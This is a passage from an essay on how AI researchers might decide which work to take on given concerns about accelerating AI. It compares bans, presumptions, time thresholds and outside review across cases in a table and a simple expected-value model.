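People can combine rules with judgement, for example by banning only frontier capabilities work, meaning work intended to make the most capable models better. This is close to what Soares requested, and people can follow it without estimating how much they speed up AI. The ban needs to depend on the work's purpose and not just the model's size, because a company can test a new training method on a small model before using it on its largest.

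Another approach is a presumption against any work likely to speed up AI noticeably, which researchers can rebut with strong evidence. Before they receive an attractive offer, they should decide how strong that evidence must be. Otherwise they can lower the standard until the offer meets it.

A threshold would let people ignore small effects and weigh only large ones. One minute a year is a convenient threshold, because an average capabilities researcher, who brings AI five minutes closer each year, would have to justify the work, while an average safety researcher, at half a minute, would not. A farmer who adds $60,000 a year to the economy can safely ignore the effect, which is about 7 milliseconds on the assumptions used for the bakery.

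But this threshold becomes less strict as the field grows. If the number of capabilities researchers grows ninefold and nothing else changes, each one's share falls from five minutes to about half a minute. All of them would then be below the threshold, even though together they would be advancing AI faster than before.

The last option is to ask outsiders. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. The next year, a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines for resuming it. For a single AI paper, a few reviewers might be enough. They should decide by majority, since giving each a veto would block too many useful papers. They also shouldn't profit from the result. Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, sets the same condition for people who do risky work.

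Company employees may find such advice hard to get. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with an outside evaluator, so people with confidential results would need clear permission to share them. Secrecy also harms the rest of the field. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post quotes a writer who compares interpretability tools to ordinary software, which improves because thousands of people use it and fix small faults. The writer would accept AI arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

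The table applies the four options to five cases. The times are the rough estimates for a year given earlier.

| Case | Ban on frontier capabilities work | Presumption against speeding up AI | Threshold of one minute a year | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a company's next model | Forbids it | Forbids it without very strong evidence | Requires weighing (5 minutes) | Useful, if the employer permits it |
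| Early research on human feedback | Allows it if the aim is safety | Depends on how large a speedup the researcher expects | Allows average safety work (half a minute), but the true effect may have been far larger | Useful, especially before a product launch |
| Publishing an interpretability result | Allows it if the aim is safety | Allows most results, but not a clear recipe for better models | Allows average results (half a minute), but not exceptional ones | Useful for exceptional results |
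| Paying for ChatGPT | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it (2.3 milliseconds) | Not worth the trouble |
| Farming | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it (7 milliseconds) | Not worth the trouble |

All four options allow farming and ChatGPT, so the hermitage objection doesn't apply to any of them. They differ mainly on research.

Research on training AI with human feedback is the hardest case. If critics are right about its role in ChatGPT, it may have sped up AI much more than an ordinary career in capabilities research, yet a ban on frontier work would have allowed it. An average across safety projects wouldn't have shown the danger either. A reviewer might have noticed it by asking what products the method would make possible and whether the company planned to release them.

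### Incoherent rules and costly ones

The possibility version of the rule forbids every available option, so it can't guide action. People can follow the ban, the presumption and the threshold. Outside review is a procedure rather than a rule, so the reviewers still need a standard for deciding. People can also follow Byrnes's method, but it takes a lot of effort and depends on honest judgement.

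How much a ban costs depends on how often the work would do good and how well people can tell. Suppose someone receives ten job offers. One job would do 4 units of good and each of the other nine would do 1 unit of harm. A person who refuses them all achieves 0. A person who always recognises the good job, but also mistakes a fraction *e* of the harmful jobs for good ones, can expect to achieve

4 − 9*e*,

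assuming for simplicity that they could take several of the jobs. Judging each offer is better than refusing them all if *e* is below about 44%. If the good job would do only 1 unit of good, *e* would have to be below about 11%.

A ban makes most sense for work that usually does harm and that people have strong reasons to misjudge. Frontier capabilities jobs fit this description for anyone who thinks AI is much more dangerous if it arrives sooner. Safety papers don't fit it if most of them help, because a ban would block many good papers along with a few bad ones.

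Someone who adopts a ban to reduce harm may find a case where breaking it would clearly reduce harm. They can keep to the ban anyway, because people with a salary at stake often feel sure of exceptions that turn out to be mistakes. That reason is much weaker if several well-informed people with nothing to gain agree that the exception is justified. Someone who accepts their advice has replaced the absolute ban with a presumption that other people can rebut.
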